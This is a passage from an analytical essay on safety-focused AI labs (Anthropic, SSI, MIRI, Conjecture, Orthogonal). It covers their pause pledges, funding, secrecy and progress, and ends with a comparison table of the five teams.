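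The new condition makes the policy weakest in a close race, when developers have the most reason to cut corners. In mid-November, Anthropic's best public model was level with OpenAI's. If the two companies' unreleased models were equally close, Anthropic had no significant lead, and the policy wouldn't have required it to pause even if its safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic's defenders can cite Gan's model to argue that a company gains little by slowing down alone, but this was already true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. People who took a job there or supported the company because of the promise learned that Anthropic would keep it only while doing so didn't hurt the company too much. Anthropic also lost some bargaining power, because a rival has less reason to slow down in exchange for a promise that may change.

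Anthropic stopped some of its training that summer without being obliged to. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. The episode is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some delay for safety. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a whole training run for six months while OpenAI moved ahead.

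On the day of the stock-market launch, Amodei promised that the company would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise sounds stronger than the February policy, and he made no exception for a close rival. But it depends on the company's own confidence, and Amodei didn't say what evidence would be enough or who could overrule him.

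Some safety advocates no longer believe such assurances. An open letter that week called the company's course a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on AI that improves itself. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to charity, which gives them less personal reason to hurry, but the company still has to pay its suppliers and its new shareholders still want growth.

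Anthropic shows that a small group with a strong concern for safety can reach the frontier, at least if its members have worked there before. To stay there, it needed more chips each year, which required investors and customers, and it dropped its original promise to pause. We can't tell from one company whether growth was the cause. Its leaders may have decided that a pause by Anthropic alone would do no good. But a team that makes a similar promise should expect it to become harder to keep as the company grows.

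### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

SSI tried to avoid this problem by having no products to sell in the meantime. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who had earlier invested in Conjecture. The company said on its website that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Under this "straight-shot" plan, it would release nothing until it reached its goal, so it wouldn't have to hurry to keep customers or beat competitors.

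The most detailed outside account is *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch. It estimates that Safe Superintelligence has roughly 50 employees and has raised about $8 billion in three funding rounds.

| Date | Amount raised | Reported value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
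| July 2026 | $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its 'closely guarded research'* (2026) takes the $5 billion figure from a Reuters report. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave a total of $7 billion, but the three rounds add up to $8 billion. That is $160 million per employee, nearly six times what Discovery Loop raised per person.

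SSI has stayed small, but it has so few people that it can lose much of its leadership at once. In June 2025, Meta reportedly tried to buy the company and failed. Gross then left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and Sutskever became SSI's chief executive.

Sutskever's plan has also become less strict. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he conceded that even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve releasing the AI gradually. He thought people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it, and that engineers have usually made complex systems safer by using them and correcting their failures. The second point is a strong objection to his company's original plan. If people find a system's flaws mainly by using it, a team that releases nothing until it has a superintelligence can learn about them only from its own tests.

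Sutskever gave the interview in November 2025, as 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) states, eight months before the Nvidia agreement. FutureSearch misdates it to July 2026, which makes his change of tone look like preparation for a launch. In the interview, he argued that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that progress would again depend on research. He thinks a basic fault of current models is that they generalise much worse than people do.

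This is close to Byrnes's view that ideas matter more than computing power, which would favour a small team. But Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to give SSI access to its new Vera Rubin machines, and SSI expects to have ten times its present computing power within a year, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. So even if his researchers have found a better idea, they apparently need far more computing power to develop it.

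Nvidia invested in SSI after what it called "rare access" to SSI's research. This is the best public sign that SSI has something of value, because Nvidia has experts who could judge it. But Nvidia hasn't explained what it saw. It also sells the machines SSI will use, so some of its investment may come back as sales. The agreement also makes SSI less closed. The two companies will work together on Nvidia's present and future hardware, drawing on what SSI's researchers expect AI to need. If they succeed, Nvidia can sell the better chips to SSI's rivals, so SSI could speed up the whole industry without publishing a paper.

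In August 2026, several people expected SSI to release its first model. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that the company planned to do so that month. Martin Casado, a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in SSI, said he had access to the most important new model of the year, but didn't name the developer. No launch followed. By October, FutureSearch still knew of no model, product or paper from SSI, and had lowered its estimate that the company would publicly release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%.

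FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI will have released nothing by the end of 2028. If SSI does release something, FutureSearch thinks the most likely form is a research paper or demonstration (30%), and the next most likely is a model people can use online (21%). It expects SSI to have a frontier-class model around April 2031. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would conclude that SSI will be about four years too late, unless its secret research is much better than outsiders assume.

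SSI's promise to release nothing makes it almost impossible for outsiders to learn whether it is failing, because its silence is weak evidence either way. Suppose an observer gives SSI a 20% chance of having made a breakthrough. With that promise in place, SSI would probably stay silent perhaps 90% of the time if it had made one and 95% of the time if it hadn't. Two years of silence would then lower the observer's estimate only from 20% to 19%. If an ordinary start-up would stay silent about a breakthrough only 10% of the time, the same silence would lower the estimate to less than 3%.

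### How much five cases can show

One of the five teams reached the frontier, but five teams are too few to estimate the chance of success precisely. Even if they were a random sample of safety-focused teams, the usual 95% interval would run from 0.5% to 72%. People discuss these five because they had famous founders, raised a lot of money or wrote about their plans. Teams that closed after a year without publishing anything are missing, and including them would probably lower the success rate.

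The five teams also started with very different experience. Anthropic's founders came from a leading company and SSI's best-known founder had been that company's chief scientist, while MIRI, Conjecture and Orthogonal had no comparable experience of training frontier models. The pattern fits the idea that a team has to start near the frontier to reach it, but it fits equally well with the idea that investors fund people they have heard of and that funding decides the result.

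It is also hard to tell how much being small or secretive affected the teams that fell short. MIRI tried an unusually difficult approach and kept it private. Conjecture changed direction after eight months, hired quickly and had to develop products at the same time. Either team's research might have failed even if it had published more. SSI could still turn out to be the best or worst example of a closed team, depending on results that only its staff and Nvidia have seen.

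None of the five teams has shown that it can align a system more capable than the people who built it. Anthropic's record is evidence about whether a careful developer can reach the frontier and keep its promises there, but not yet about whether that developer's AGI would be safer than anyone else's.

| Team | What it set out to build | Size and money | What it shared | What it produced | Position in late 2026 |
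|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A self-improving AI from 2000; new foundations for alignable AI from 2017 | $7.7 million spent in 2020, its largest year | Much of its theory, but not its main private programme | Research on agents; no announced AI system | Campaigns for an international halt |
| Conjecture | AI with limited capabilities and human-like reasoning | About $10 million in 2022; at least 22 people by 2023 | Early research and its secrecy policy, but few details of its main plan | Interpretability research and a transcription tool | Described as an alignment start-up; no frontier model |
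| Orthogonal | AI that pursues a goal written in mathematics | A handful of people | The outline of its goal | A proposal, QACI | No announced AI system |
| Anthropic | Frontier models with a focus on safety | Seven founders in 2021; over $107 billion raised in November 2026 | Safety research and test results, but not its best training methods | Claude | At the frontier, and a public company |
| SSI | A safe superintelligence, with no earlier product | About 50 people and $8 billion | Almost nothing, except with Nvidia | Nothing public as of October | Expanding its computing power tenfold |
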